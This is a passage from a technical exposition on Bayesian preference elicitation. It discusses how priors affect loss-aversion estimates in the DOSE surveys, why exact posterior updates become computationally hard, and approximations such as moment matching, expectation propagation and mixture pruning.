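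A later version of the survey asked people to choose between nothing and a 50–50 gamble to win $10 or lose $12. Suppose a participant has a ρ of 1 and a 12% chance of making a mistake on each question. Without mistakes, they would accept this gamble only if λ were below 10/12, or 0.83. The estimate of λ starts at 2.3. If they accept once, it falls to 1.29, which still counts as loss-averse, so a single reckless answer would not be enough to classify them as loss-tolerant. If they accept a second time, it falls to 0.60.

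The prior on ρ doesn't explain the result either. Accepting the gamble without a mistake requires λ to be below (10/12)^ρ, which is 0.96 when ρ is 0.2 and 0.73 when ρ is 1.7. The prior on ρ affects how loss-tolerant the person seems, but every value in its range puts λ below 1.

The prior also cannot explain the gap between adults and students, because the estimates for both groups started from the same prior. If the adults answered less consistently, the prior would have influenced their estimates more, but it would have raised those estimates and narrowed the gap.

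Other evidence from the choices points the same way. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, in *Online Appendix for “Looming Large or Seeming Small?”*, report the share of people who accepted at least one gamble that loses money on average:

| | US adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-question survey | 48% | 12% |
| Twenty-question survey | 64% | 35% |

They also estimated λ without a prior, using only the ratios of gains to losses that each person had accepted. This classified 53% of the adults as loss-tolerant. The uniform prior had still influenced which gambles people saw, but the participants also completed fixed lists of choices, which involved no prior. Depending on the list, 10% to 42% of people could not be given an estimate because they chose extreme or plainly inferior options. Among the rest, 39% to 62% were loss-tolerant.

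An informative prior from the laboratory could have hidden the finding. If λ has a Gaussian distribution among students, a median of 1.84 with 10% of people below 1 implies a standard deviation of about 0.66. Suppose an analyst uses this distribution as the prior for a typical US adult, whose answers alone would give an estimate of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.5. Shrinkage toward the students' median would raise the estimate to 1.30, and the person would appear loss-averse. The survey's uniform prior would give an estimate of about 1.02.

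This wrong prior is realistic, because before the survey an analyst could have cited many published experiments to support it. It doesn't rule anything out, so a long interview would eventually correct it, but ten questions might not be enough.

### Does the choice of questions depend on the prior?

In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, an earlier version of the work, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) used data from 120 laboratory participants who had each answered 140 questions. They replayed each person's answers in different orders and checked how quickly the estimates approached those based on all 140. They ordered the questions at random, using DOSE with the uniform prior, or using DOSE with a better-informed prior that they called optimal.

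They always used the uniform prior to calculate the estimates, so the comparison isolates the prior's effect on the choice of questions. Neither the car-rental nor the prenatal experiment isolated this effect.

After 20 questions selected with the uniform prior, the estimates of both ρ and λ correlated above 0.8 with the final estimates. Random questions did much worse, especially for λ. The better-informed prior did only slightly better than the uniform one. In Wang and Boutilier's flight-booking simulations, questions selected with a uniform prior were also useful for people whose utilities came from a sharply peaked distribution.

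Chapman and colleagues conclude from their simulations that their implementation of DOSE is robust to the choice of prior. The replayed answers support this for question selection when a vague prior replaces a good one, but they don't show what happens when the prior is confident and wrong.

Their simulations of accuracy have a similar limitation. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, report that DOSE is about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations. The 2018 simulations drew their 10,000 artificial participants from a distribution estimated using the same 120 people and the same ranges as the uniform prior. For example, no artificial participant could have a λ of 6, so the simulations could not show how DOSE would treat someone who did.

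### Even a flat prior does some work

Chapman and colleagues also tried maximum likelihood on the 140-question data. This method uses no prior and looks for the parameter values that make a person's answers most probable. With fewer than 40 questions, in the order the laboratories had used, it failed to produce an estimate for about a quarter of the participants. The estimates it did produce were much less accurate than the Bayesian ones.

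Such failures can occur when a person answers too consistently. If a single pair of values for ρ and λ explains every choice, raising μ always makes the answers more probable, so the search for the best μ never ends. The uniform prior stops it at 8. The estimate of that person's μ therefore depends partly on the limit, and a limit of 16 would have made the person appear more consistent.

After all 140 questions, the prior hardly mattered. Maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimates correlated at 0.85 for risk aversion and 0.95 for loss aversion, and they typically differed by less than 2%.

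*Considerations for choosing a prior* also notes that samples in economic experiments in general can be small enough for the prior to have a substantial influence, even when the analyst has simply accepted a flat default. One remedy is to choose a prior whose 5% and 95% points match values the analyst considers reasonable.

An analyst who makes the prior as vague as possible can end up with an absurd one. For example, they might avoid limits on ρ and give its logarithm a Gaussian prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. This prior gives a probability of only 12% that a 50–50 gamble for $100 or nothing is worth between $10 and $90 to the person. Most of the remaining probability is on people who would sell the gamble for pennies or refuse almost $100 for it. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability that it is worth between $10 and $90 rises to 86%.

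Wrong priors can do more lasting damage when the analyst is choosing between theories. In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024) use simulations of both parameter estimation and model selection to study how the prior affects adaptive experiments. The robust practices they recommend are for model selection.

A simple calculation shows why the prior affects comparing theories more than estimating λ. Suppose a person's answers establish that λ is between 0.8 and 1.2. If the analyst doubles the range of the uniform prior, from 0–4.6 to 0–9.2, the estimate of λ stays the same. But the prior now gives half as much probability to values between 0.8 and 1.2, which halves the probability of the answers under the theory that includes λ. Its odds against a rival theory without a loss parameter therefore also halve. Further answers don't remove this factor of two, although they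 may eventually outweigh it.

### The prior compared with the utility function

An analyst also has to choose a form for the utility function. Chapman and colleagues tested this choice in simulations that kept the priors uniform. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| Utility function | Error in λ, 10 questions | Error in λ, 20 questions | Error in ρ, 10 questions | Error in ρ, 20 questions |
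|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power function, correctly assumed throughout | 21% | 14% | 21% | 16% |
| Exponential function, wrongly assumed throughout | 23% | 16% | – | – |
| Exponential for choosing questions, power for the estimates | 21% | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| Power function with separate exponents for gains and losses | 85% | 63% | 21% | 16% |

Assuming an exponential utility function did little harm. The questions chosen under this somewhat wrong model were still good, and the analyst could undo most of the harm afterwards by recalculating the estimates with the right function.

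In the last row, by contrast, the artificial participants had separate exponents for gains and losses, and the analyst had to estimate both. The average error in λ roughly quadrupled, even though the model was correct. Part of the increase comes from participants with a tiny λ, for whom a small absolute error is a huge percentage. Leaving out the lowest 10% of λ values reduces the average error to 36%, still much higher than in the simpler model.

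Separate exponents also change what λ means. Suppose a person is indifferent between nothing and a 50–50 gamble to win $10 or lose $8. If the exponent is 0.8 for both gains and losses, λ is (10/8)^0.8, or 1.20, and the person is loss-averse. If it is 0.8 for gains and 1 for losses, λ is 10^0.8 / 8, or 0.79, and the same person is loss-tolerant. Measuring in cents instead of dollars reduces λ further, to 0.31. When the exponents differ, a uniform prior on λ from 0 to 4.6 is therefore a different assumption in dollars than in cents.

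The real survey data follow the same pattern. Chapman and colleagues found that an exponential function gave almost the same estimates of λ as the power function. But when they used separate exponents for gains and losses, they estimated that more than two thirds of the US population was loss-tolerant.

Other researchers have found even greater sensitivity to modelling choices. Chapman and colleagues point out that von Gaudecker and co-authors' 2011 estimates of median loss aversion (λ) in a broad population ranged from 0.12 to 4.47, depending on the estimation method. In the earlier example, changing the prior from uniform to the student-based Gaussian moved a typical person's λ by only about 0.3.

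The reference point, which separates gains from losses, matters too. Participants in the survey received $10 at the start to cover any losses. If they had counted this money as part of every outcome, even a loss would have felt like a smaller gain. Chapman and colleagues fitted a model that treats $10 as the reference point, and it predicted only 53.5% of the choices correctly, compared with 88% for their main model. A better prior could not have fixed the alternative model, because it described the outcomes incorrectly.

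### The prior compared with the response model

Assumptions about mistakes can also have a large effect. Chapman and colleagues simulated a common survey question in which people choose one gamble from a menu of six. When each artificial participant compared the gambles two at a time, with a chance of a mistake in each comparison, the average error in the estimated risk aversion was 35%. When participants instead chose from all six at once, with better gambles more likely to be chosen, the average error was 94%, although their utility functions came from the same distribution.

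The 2019 survey suggests that mistakes can also hide real patterns. Using DOSE, which estimates each person's consistency, Chapman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.21 between cognitive ability and risk aversion. When they measured risk aversion with a fixed list of choices, they found this relationship only after restricting the data to people whose μ was above the median.

Their finding of widespread loss tolerance doesn't seem to come from careless answers. Removing the participants most likely to have rushed through the survey barely changed the distribution of the estimates.

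Even a separate μ for each person may be too simple. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* lets the amount of noise differ between gambles with only gains, only losses, and both, because there is no reason to assume that people are equally consistent in all three. If someone is careful about gains but erratic about losses, a model with a single μ gives too much weight to their answers about losses, so each of those answers moves the estimate of λ too far from the prior.

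## When is the exact update hard?

The exact update is easy when a few parameters describe the whole utility function, or when the prior treats utilities as independent and each question concerns only one of them. Otherwise the answers make many utilities depend on one another, and the integral in Bayes' rule usually has no simple solution. Every extra parameter also makes the exact update require more computation. For example, a model with separate noise levels for gains, losses and mixed gambles has two more parameters than DOSE.

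### A few parameters fit on a grid

DOSE has three unknowns: ρ, λ and μ. An analyst can pick 20 values of each and list every combination, which gives 20³ = 8,000 cells. After an answer, the analyst multiplies each cell's probability by the probability that a person with those parameters would give that answer, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. This sum replaces the integral. The method works with any prior and any response model, and a computer does it almost instantly.

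A grid is an approximation. With 20 values of λ between 0 and 4.6, neighbouring values are 0.24 apart. But halving the spacing of all three parameters takes only about eight times as much computation.

With ten parameters, the grid has 20¹⁰ cells, or about 10¹³. At a billion cells a second, processing one answer would take nearly three hours, and storing the grid would take about 80 terabytes. The 13 weights in the prenatal problem would need 8 × 10¹⁶ cells, and 66 separate utilities would need 7 × 10⁸⁵, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This growth is a practical reason to assume something like a power function, whether or not people's utilities follow one.

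### Rectangles and triangles

Without a parametric form, the difficulty depends on the questions. Take two outcomes with utilities u₁ and u₂ and a uniform prior, so every point in the unit square is equally likely. If the person says, without error, that u₁ is at least 0.6, the remaining points form a rectangle. The mean of u₁ rises to 0.8, the mean of u₂ stays at 0.5, and the two utilities are still independent. An analyst who asks only questions of this kind can update each utility separately. For 66 outcomes, this takes 66 small grids with 1,320 cells in total.

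Now suppose the person chooses between a gamble with a 50% chance of outcome 1 (otherwise the worst outcome) and outcome 2 for sure. Choosing the gamble means u₁/2 is at least u₂. The boundary cuts diagonally across the square and leaves a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). Its area, 0.25, is the probability of this answer under the prior. The mean of u₁ is now 2/3 and the mean of u₂ is 1/6.

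The two utilities are also no longer independent, and their correlation is 0.5. If the person next says that u₁ is at least 0.6, the mean of u₂ rises from 0.167 to 0.204, although the question was not about outcome 2. Separate grids for the two utilities would leave the mean of u₂ at 0.167.

A question about a single outcome can also cut diagonally if several parameters determine that outcome's utility. In the car-rental problem, a question about a whole car would constrain 13 unknown numbers at once. Braziunas and Boutilier avoided this by asking questions whose answers each depended on only one of these numbers.

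In general, a person who prefers a gamble with probabilities pᵢ to one with probabilities qᵢ reveals that

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · uᵢ ≥ 0

This inequality keeps the utility functions in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Several answers together leave a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the prior is uniform and the answers contain no errors, the posterior is also uniform over the polytope, and the normalising constant in Bayes' rule is the polytope's volume.

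The difficulty of the exact update depends more on how the questions link outcomes than on how many outcomes the model has. Ten comparisons of ten separate pairs of outcomes give ten two-dimensional problems, which are easy. If the comparisons instead form a chain, with each one sharing an outcome with the next, they give a single eleven-dimensional problem.

### How hard is it to compute a volume?

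Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard. A fast method for any #P-hard problem would give a fast way to count the solutions to every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

One half-space is enough to make the problem hard, as Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, points out. So a single answer can be enough. Suppose an analyst offers a gamble over n outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, or a chance l of the best outcome. If the person takes the chance of the best outcome, the remaining volume is

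1 / (n! · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ) × Σ (−1)^|S| · max(0, l − Σ pᵢ)ⁿ

where the outer sum runs over every subset S of the outcomes and the inner sum over the outcomes in S. Ten outcomes give 1,024 subsets, which is no trouble. Sixty-six give 7 × 10¹⁹.

The theorem covers probabilities with any number of digits. If the analyst instead states all probabilities in whole percentages, the inner sum can take only 101 values, from 0 to 100%. The analyst can then group the subsets by that value and get the exact volume quickly, even with 66 outcomes.

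Round numbers don't help with a series of comparisons between sure outcomes. Under a uniform prior, all n! rankings of n outcomes are equally likely, so the remaining volume is the share of rankings that fit the answers. The software paper *Volesti* (2020) gives an example with five items and four comparisons. Nine of the 120 rankings fit, so the four answers have a prior probability of 7.5%. The posterior mean of each item's utility is its average rank over those nine rankings, divided by six, where the worst item has rank 1.

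Counting the rankings that fit is also #P-hard. The standard exact method takes roughly 2ⁿ time for n outcomes, and *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (2026) lowers this to about 1.791ⁿ. Ignoring smaller factors, the faster method takes about 115,000 steps for 20 outcomes and 5 × 10¹⁶ for 66. Exact volumes of general polytopes have been harder to compute in practice. *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (2014) put the limit of the programs then available at around ten dimensions.

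Approximating the volume is easier. In 1989, Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a randomised method that, with high probability, comes as close to the true volume as the user likes, in time that grows only as a power of the number of dimensions. Methods without randomness have weaker guarantees. Gunluk's method is fast for a small, fixed number of constraints, but only if none of their coefficients is negative. An analyst can reverse the sign of an outcome's coefficient by replacing uᵢ with 1 − uᵢ, but this fails if the coefficient is positive in one answer's constraint and negative in another's.

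A running-time bound that grows as a power of the number of dimensions can still be large. According to the survey *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023), the first randomised method with a guarantee for counting rankings had a bound proportional to n⁸(log n)³. For 66 outcomes, this is about 3 × 10¹⁶, close to the figure for the exact method. Later methods have better bounds, and actual running times can be far below the bounds. For the example with nine rankings, *Volesti* reports an estimate of 9.01, computed in milliseconds.

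For elicitation, these theorems rule out a fast exact formula that works for every set of gambles, but approximate volumes can still support good recommendations. An analyst with a tolerance of 0.01 doesn't need a volume to twelve digits, and response errors usually matter far more than a 1% error in the normalising constant.

### Gaussian priors

Error-free answers truncate a Gaussian prior at the same boundaries. A yes at l = 0.6 removes the part below 0.6, and a later no at 0.8 removes the part above 0.8. In one dimension, the mean of the truncated Gaussian can be computed from the standard normal density φ and cumulative distribution function Φ. If u₁ has a prior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a yes at 0.6 raises the mean to 0.728 (ignoring the tails outside 0 to 1).

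Suppose u₂ has the same mean and standard deviation as u₁, and a correlation of 0.5 with it. The same answer then raises the mean of u₂ to 0.614. An analyst wants a prior learned from other people to let an answer about one outcome inform the estimate of another in this way, and the update is still easy to compute after one answer. With more answers, correlation in the prior makes the update hard even when each question is about only one outcome. After answers about ten correlated outcomes, the normalising constant is the probability that a ten-dimensional Gaussian falls inside a box, which has no general formula.

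The exact update is hard when answers are yes or no. If people instead state a number with Gaussian error, as in the earlier shrinkage example, the posterior stays Gaussian however many outcomes there are and however strongly they correlate. Boutilier mentions in a footnote that some forms of question allow this kind of update, but people find those questions hard to answer.

### Mistakes multiply the pieces

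An error-free answer removes the part of the distribution that contradicts it, but an answer that might be mistaken only reweights the distribution. Suppose a person says yes at threshold l and answers wrongly 3% of the time. The analyst multiplies the density above l by 0.97 and the density below l by 0.03, then rescales. A single Gaussian becomes a mixture of two truncated Gaussians, one on each side of l.

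Each further answer can split every piece in two. Boutilier notes that there can be 2ᵗ pieces after t questions, which is about a million after 20 questions and a billion after 30. Analysts usually limit the number by dropping unlikely pieces or fitting a simpler mixture, which makes the posterior approximate.

Comparisons between gambles have the same effect on a uniform prior, except that the pieces are polytopes. The number of pieces also depends on the number of utilities. With two utilities, 20 answers correspond to 20 lines that divide a square into at most 211 pieces. With 20 or more utilities, 20 answers can produce the full million pieces, and the analyst needs the volume of each piece.

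### Why questions about one outcome stay easy

The analyst can avoid this doubling if the utilities are independent under the prior and each question concerns one outcome. The probability of an answer then depends on a single utility, so the posterior is a product of separate distributions, one for each outcome, and the analyst never has to write out the combined pieces.

If the analyst asks tᵢ questions about outcome i, their thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most tᵢ + 1 intervals. Within each interval, a fixed error rate multiplies the prior by a constant. Adding up over n outcomes and t questions gives

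Σ (tᵢ + 1) = t + n

intervals in total. Twenty questions about 66 outcomes therefore need at most 86 intervals, even if the combined distribution has a million pieces.

The table shows the update for one outcome with a uniform prior and a 12% error rate, after a yes at 0.6 and a no at 0.8.

| Range of u(s) | Prior probability | Probability of both answers | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
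| 0 to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.106 | 0.09 |

The posterior is flat within each range, so its mean is 0.26 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.9, or about 0.61. A third question would split one of the three ranges and change the weights.

Mixtures of uniform distributions suit standard gamble questions well because cutting a uniform distribution at a threshold gives two uniform distributions. The posterior therefore belongs to the same family as the prior, and the analyst needs only interval endpoints and weights. This let Braziunas and Boutilier keep an exact distribution over all 378 parameters throughout the interview.

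The logit model removes the flatness because the probability of an answer now varies within each interval. The independence remains, so the analyst can give each outcome its own grid. With 100 points per grid, 66 outcomes need only 6,600 numbers.

### The probit model and its exact posterior

The remaining difficult case is a correlated Gaussian prior with answers that may be wrong. Here the exact posterior has a known form if the analyst uses a probit response model. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, derive this model from a simple account of mistakes. The person judges the utility of each option with an independent Gaussian error and picks the option that seems better. If σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, then for a standard gamble question

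Pr(yes | u) = Φ((u(s) − l) / σ)

For two gambles, the difference between their expected utilities replaces u(s) − l. With suitable scaling, the curve stays within about one percentage point of the logit, so an analyst can usually choose whichever is more convenient.

A Gaussian prior does not stay Gaussian after an answer, because the logarithm of this probability is not a quadratic function of u(s). The logarithm is almost flat far above the threshold, where a yes is nearly certain, and falls more and more steeply below the threshold. An answer therefore lowers one side of the bell curve and leaves the other almost unchanged, so the posterior is lopsided.

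Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, wrote that no conjugate prior was known for such answers when there are several unknown weights. But Durante (2018), in *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals*, had already found one. For a single answer and a prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, the posterior is

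P(u | yes) = N(u; m, τ²) · Φ((u − l)/σ) / Φ((m − l)/√(σ² + τ²))

where N is the Gaussian density. The denominator is the probability of a yes. With m = 0.5, τ = 0.2, l = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, it is 0.327, and the posterior mean is 0.697. Without response errors, the mean was 0.728.

After t answers, the numerator has one factor of this kind for each answer. Each answer shows which of two options seemed better, and so gives the sign of a noisy difference in utility. Under the prior, these t differences are jointly Gaussian, and the denominator is the probability that all of them have the signs the person reported. Durante showed that the posterior always belongs to the family of unified skew-normal distributions, which are Gaussians with added skewness.

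The difficult part now has one dimension per answer, regardless of the number of utilities. This suits elicitation, where there are many outcomes and few answers. *Bayesian Conjugacy in Probit, Tobit, Multinomial Probit and Extensions* (Anceschi, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) describes the formulas as practical for any number of parameters, as long as there are no more than a few hundred answers.

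Durante tested the approach on medical data (gene measurements from tissue samples) with 517 unknown coefficients and 50 yes-or-no observations. It drew 887 independent samples a second from the exact posterior, about 46 times as many as the fastest of three standard sampling methods produced. An interview with 50 yes-or-no questions about 517 utilities would have the same mathematical form.

The update formula is exact, but a computer still has to estimate the multidimensional Gaussian probabilities in it numerically. The description of the posterior also grows with each answer, unlike that of an ordinary conjugate prior. After 20 answers about 66 outcomes, it includes a 20 × 20 matrix and a 66 × 20 matrix. A Gaussian also allows utilities below 0 and above 1, and excluding those values for all 66 outcomes would add 66 dimensions to the probability in the denominator.

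The result also covers whole utility curves. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) explain in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that a Gaussian process prior with probit answers gives a skewed Gaussian process posterior, which an analyst can sample from efficiently.

Small changes to the model can mean that the posterior no longer has a known exact form. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023), people can pick several laptops from a list because none of them is better in every respect, such as both speed and weight. The posterior is then no longer a skewed Gaussian process. A hierarchical prior causes a similar problem because Durante's formula holds for any given population mean and covariance, but not when the analyst is also estimating them. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes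 for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the exact posterior as intractable for a model with several unknown preference types, even though the answers follow a probit model.

### Priors chosen because they are easy

Analysts often choose a prior because they can update it. Boutilier used mixtures of uniform distributions in his experiments because the updates and averages were simple to compute. The approximate Gaussian prior in the car-rental test was also a mixture of ten uniform distributions. Neither choice was based on evidence that people's utilities are spread evenly within intervals.

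The shape is probably the less serious compromise, since enough intervals can approximate almost any curve. Assuming independence can do more harm. In the example with correlated utilities, a yes about outcome 1 raised the mean of u₂ to 0.614, but an analyst who assumes independence leaves it at 0.5. If the person must then choose between outcome 2 for sure and a 55% chance of the best outcome, that analyst recommends the gamble, while one who models the correlation recommends outcome 2. Asking about outcome 2 directly can correct the error, but a short interview may not have room for another question.

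A prior built from types can keep some of the dependence between utilities. If utilities are independent within each of K types, the analyst needs at most K × (t + n) intervals, plus a probability for each type. In Boutilier's problem with seven decisions, the prior has six equally likely types. The first six outcomes are arranged in a circle, and each type strongly likes a different pair of neighbours. If the person says, without error, that u₁ is above 0.9, only two types remain. The mean of u₂ then rises from 0.35 to 0.5, and the mean of u₃ falls from 0.35 to 0.05. After 20 questions, the exact posterior needs at most 162 intervals.

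Boutilier could write down those six types because he had invented the problem. An analyst working with real people has to estimate the types, and Chajewska and Koller's simulations showed that this can require data from thousands of people.

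## What replaces the exact update?

Analysts replace the exact posterior with either a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, or a sample of utility functions. A Gaussian is quick to update, but it is symmetric, and yes-or-no answers tend to make the posterior lopsided. A sample can take any shape, but it needs more computation and can include too few of the utility functions that matter. Both errors get worse if the analyst discards earlier answers and updates only the approximation.

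### Refitting a Gaussian after each answer

One approach, called moment matching, replaces the posterior after each answer with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. Chajewska and colleagues proposed it for priors in which utilities are correlated, although they treated utilities as independent in their prenatal testing experiments.

Suppose u₁ and u₂ each have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.8. The person says, without error, that u₁ is above 0.6. The update has three steps:

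1. Cut off the distribution of u₁ at 0.6. The part that remains has a mean of 0.728 and a standard deviation of 0.104.
2. Replace that part with a Gaussian that has the same mean and standard deviation.
3. Carry the change over to u₂ through the relation between the two utilities in the prior, u₂ = 0.5 + 0.8 · (u₁ − 0.5) + e, where e is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12.

The answer is only about u₁, so it leaves this relation and the noise e unchanged. The mean of u₁ rose by 0.228, so the mean of u₂ rises by 0.8 × 0.228, to 0.683. The standard deviation of u₂ falls to 0.146. The correlation also falls, from 0.8 to 0.57, because u₁ now varies less while the noise is as large as before.

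These figures are exact after one answer, but the refitted Gaussian has the wrong shape. About 11% of its probability is below 0.6, where the true distribution of u₁ has none.

With 66 outcomes, the analyst recalculates 66 means and 2,211 variances and covariances, which takes a computer well under a millisecond. For a choice between two gambles, the difference in their expected utilities replaces u₁.

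The approximation error acts like a wrong prior for the next answer. Suppose the analyst asks whether u₁ is above 0.7, and the person says no. Now u₁ must lie between 0.6 and 0.7, and its exact mean is 0.647. The refitted Gaussian gives 0.627, because 27% of its remaining probability lies below 0.6, a range the first answer had ruled out. Before the second answer, it also gave "no" a probability of 39%, when the correct figure was 49%.

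Chajewska and colleagues used the refitted Gaussian to choose questions but the correct distribution to decide when to stop. Their method for finding the best threshold requires the means of the other utilities to be linear functions of the utility being asked about. That holds for a Gaussian but not for a Gaussian with a piece cut off.

Deciding when to stop requires only one number, the expected utility loss. It was estimated by drawing utility functions from the correct distribution, finding the best decision for each and averaging the losses. The number of draws was bounded using Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that 50,000 draws give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value, with 95% confidence, if losses can range from 0 to 1. In practice far fewer draws are usually enough.

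This division makes sense because a poor question wastes a little of the person's time, while stopping at the wrong moment can produce a bad recommendation. The two distributions can also imply different stopping points. After the yes at 0.6, outcome 1 is certainly better than a 60% chance of the best outcome, so the expected loss from recommending it is zero. Under the refitted Gaussian the loss is 0.005, so an analyst with a lower tolerance would keep asking about a choice the person has already settled.

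If answers may be wrong, the new means still have an exact formula under the probit response model. Let d be the difference in expected utility between the option the person chose and the other one, and let σ be the standard deviation of the error in their judgement. The new mean of uᵢ is

mᵢ + [φ(t) / Φ(t)] · Cov(uᵢ, d) / √(Var(d) + σ²), with t = E[d] / √(Var(d) + σ²)

where mᵢ is the old mean. With σ = 0.1, the yes at 0.6 raises the mean of u₁ to 0.697 and that of u₂ to 0.658, less than an error-free answer would. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive this formula for comparisons between two items under a Gaussian process. They caution that it is exact only as a single step from a Gaussian. After several answers that Gaussian is already an approximation, so the formula almost never gives the same mean as refitting the model to all the answers.

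### Expectation propagation

Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, wanted updates fast enough for a live conversation. In their model, each attribute value of an item, such as a computer's type of processor, has a weight, and the item's utility is the sum of its weights. The prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian. When a person prefers one item to another, the analyst

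1. adds up the means and variances of the weights to get the distribution of the difference in utility,
2. cuts off the part that contradicts the answer and matches the mean and variance of the rest, and
3. passes the change back to the individual weights, in proportion to their variances.

Weights that the two items share cancel out. Guo and Sanner adapted this scheme from TrueSkill, which rates players in teams by treating a team's skill as the sum of its members' skills.

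For 20 items, there are 190 possible pairs and three possible answers to each, including indifference, so checking every question required 570 trial updates. This took 10.4 seconds on a desktop computer, or about 18 milliseconds per update.

The speed comes partly from keeping the weights independent, which loses information. Suppose two weights both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the person prefers the item with the first weight. The means become 0.613 and 0.387, and the exact posterior has a correlation of 0.47 between the weights. If a later answer raises the estimate of the second weight by 0.1, the first should rise by about 0.05, but under independent Gaussians it doesn't change.

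Guo and Sanner tested the method on 20 artificial items, 120 computers and 506 houses, with simulated people whose mistakes followed a different response model from the one in the update. The best ways of choosing questions still reduced the loss steadily. This was a mild test of robustness, because the simulated people rarely made mistakes except between nearly equal items. Weights went up to about 100, and a difference of 5 in total utility brought the error rate below 1%. The experiment compared ways of choosing questions, not the approximate posterior with the exact one, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the approximation lost.

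The update absorbs each answer once and then discards it, a scheme known as assumed density filtering. This makes the result depend on the order of the answers, although the exact posterior does not. Expectation propagation (EP) reduces the problem by returning to earlier answers:

1. Represent each answer by its own bell-shaped factor, which starts out flat. The approximate posterior is the prior multiplied by all the factors.
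2. Choose one answer and divide its factor out.
3. Multiply the result by the exact probability of that answer, and match the mean and variance.
4. Adjust the factor so that the product equals the new Gaussian.
5. Go through all the answers repeatedly until the factors stop changing.

The table shows the results for the two answers about u₁, a yes at 0.6 and a no at 0.7. With a single utility, the exact posterior is easy to compute, so it can serve as a check.

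| Method | Mean of u₁ | Standard deviation | Probability on values the answers exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.647 | 0.029 | 0% |
| Each answer once, yes first | 0.627 | 0.058 | 42% |
| Each answer once, no first | 0.684 | 0.071 | 53% |
| Expectation propagation | 0.647 | 0.034 | 14% |

If the person must choose between outcome 1 for sure and a 66% chance of the best outcome, an analyst who processes each answer only once will recommend either the gamble or outcome 1, depending on the order of the answers. Expectation propagation (EP) gets the mean right after about five passes through the answers, but its standard deviation is still too large because a Gaussian has to spread out to cover a distribution with sharp edges.

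Each pass takes about as much computation as updating on all the answers once, so EP remains fast in an interview with a few dozen questions. EP is not guaranteed to converge in general, but it usually does with this kind of answer.

### Mixtures

A single Gaussian works badly when the population contains distinct types. In the earlier patient example, u(s) averages 0.45 among 10% of patients and 0.75 among the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. Suppose a patient says, without error, that u(s) is below 0.6. Updating the groups separately gives a 61% probability that the patient belongs to the smaller group and a mean of 0.48 for u(s). Updating a single Gaussian with the mixture's original mean and variance instead gives a mean of 0.53. If the other treatment is worth 0.5, that difference changes the recommendation.

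Chajewska and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the analyst treats the whole mixture as one Gaussian to choose the next question. After the answer, the analyst refits each component separately and updates the components' probabilities by Bayes' rule.

When answers may be wrong, a mixture soon has too many pieces to keep. The quickest remedy is pruning, which means dropping the least probable pieces and rescaling the rest. It works as long as the dropped pieces would have stayed improbable.

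Pruning can make a mistaken answer permanent, even when the response model allows for mistakes. Suppose u(s) has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, the error rate is 3%, and the person says yes at 0.6 by mistake. The piece below 0.6 now has a probability of 4.4%, so an analyst who drops everything under 5% deletes it. If the analyst repeats the question and the person says no, the two answers should cancel and return the mean to 0.5. After pruning, the mean stays at 0.8 no matter how many times the person says no at 0.6.

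Merging is safer because it doesn't reduce any utility function's probability to zero. The analyst replaces two similar pieces with one that has their combined probability, mean and variance. But if the pieces are far apart, the merged piece puts probability in the gap between them, where the exact posterior may have almost none.

The analyst can also draw a large sample from the detailed distribution and fit a smaller mixture to it by expectation-maximisation, which Chajewska and Koller used to find types of women in the prenatal data. With 1,000 draws, five components and 66 utilities, each pass takes roughly 1,000 × 5 × 66², or 22 million, operations and finishes in a fraction of a second.

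The fit is again least reliable for the improbable pieces. Each component has 2,277 means, variances and covariances, and one with a 2% share has only about 20 draws to estimate them from. The fit may therefore distort that component or absorb it into a larger one. The result also depends on the starting guess, so analysts usually run the procedure several times. More draws help, and they take more computer time but none of the person's time.

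### Laplace and variational approximations

With a Gaussian process prior, analysts often use the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the peak of the posterior. Bonilla and colleagues used it for their sushi experiment:

1. Find the utilities with the highest posterior density by Newton's method, which repeatedly fits a parabola to the log of the density and jumps to its top.
2. Measure how sharply the log density curves at the peak.
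3. Use a Gaussian centred on the peak, with covariance (W + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹, where Σ is the prior covariance and W is the curvature that the answers contribute.

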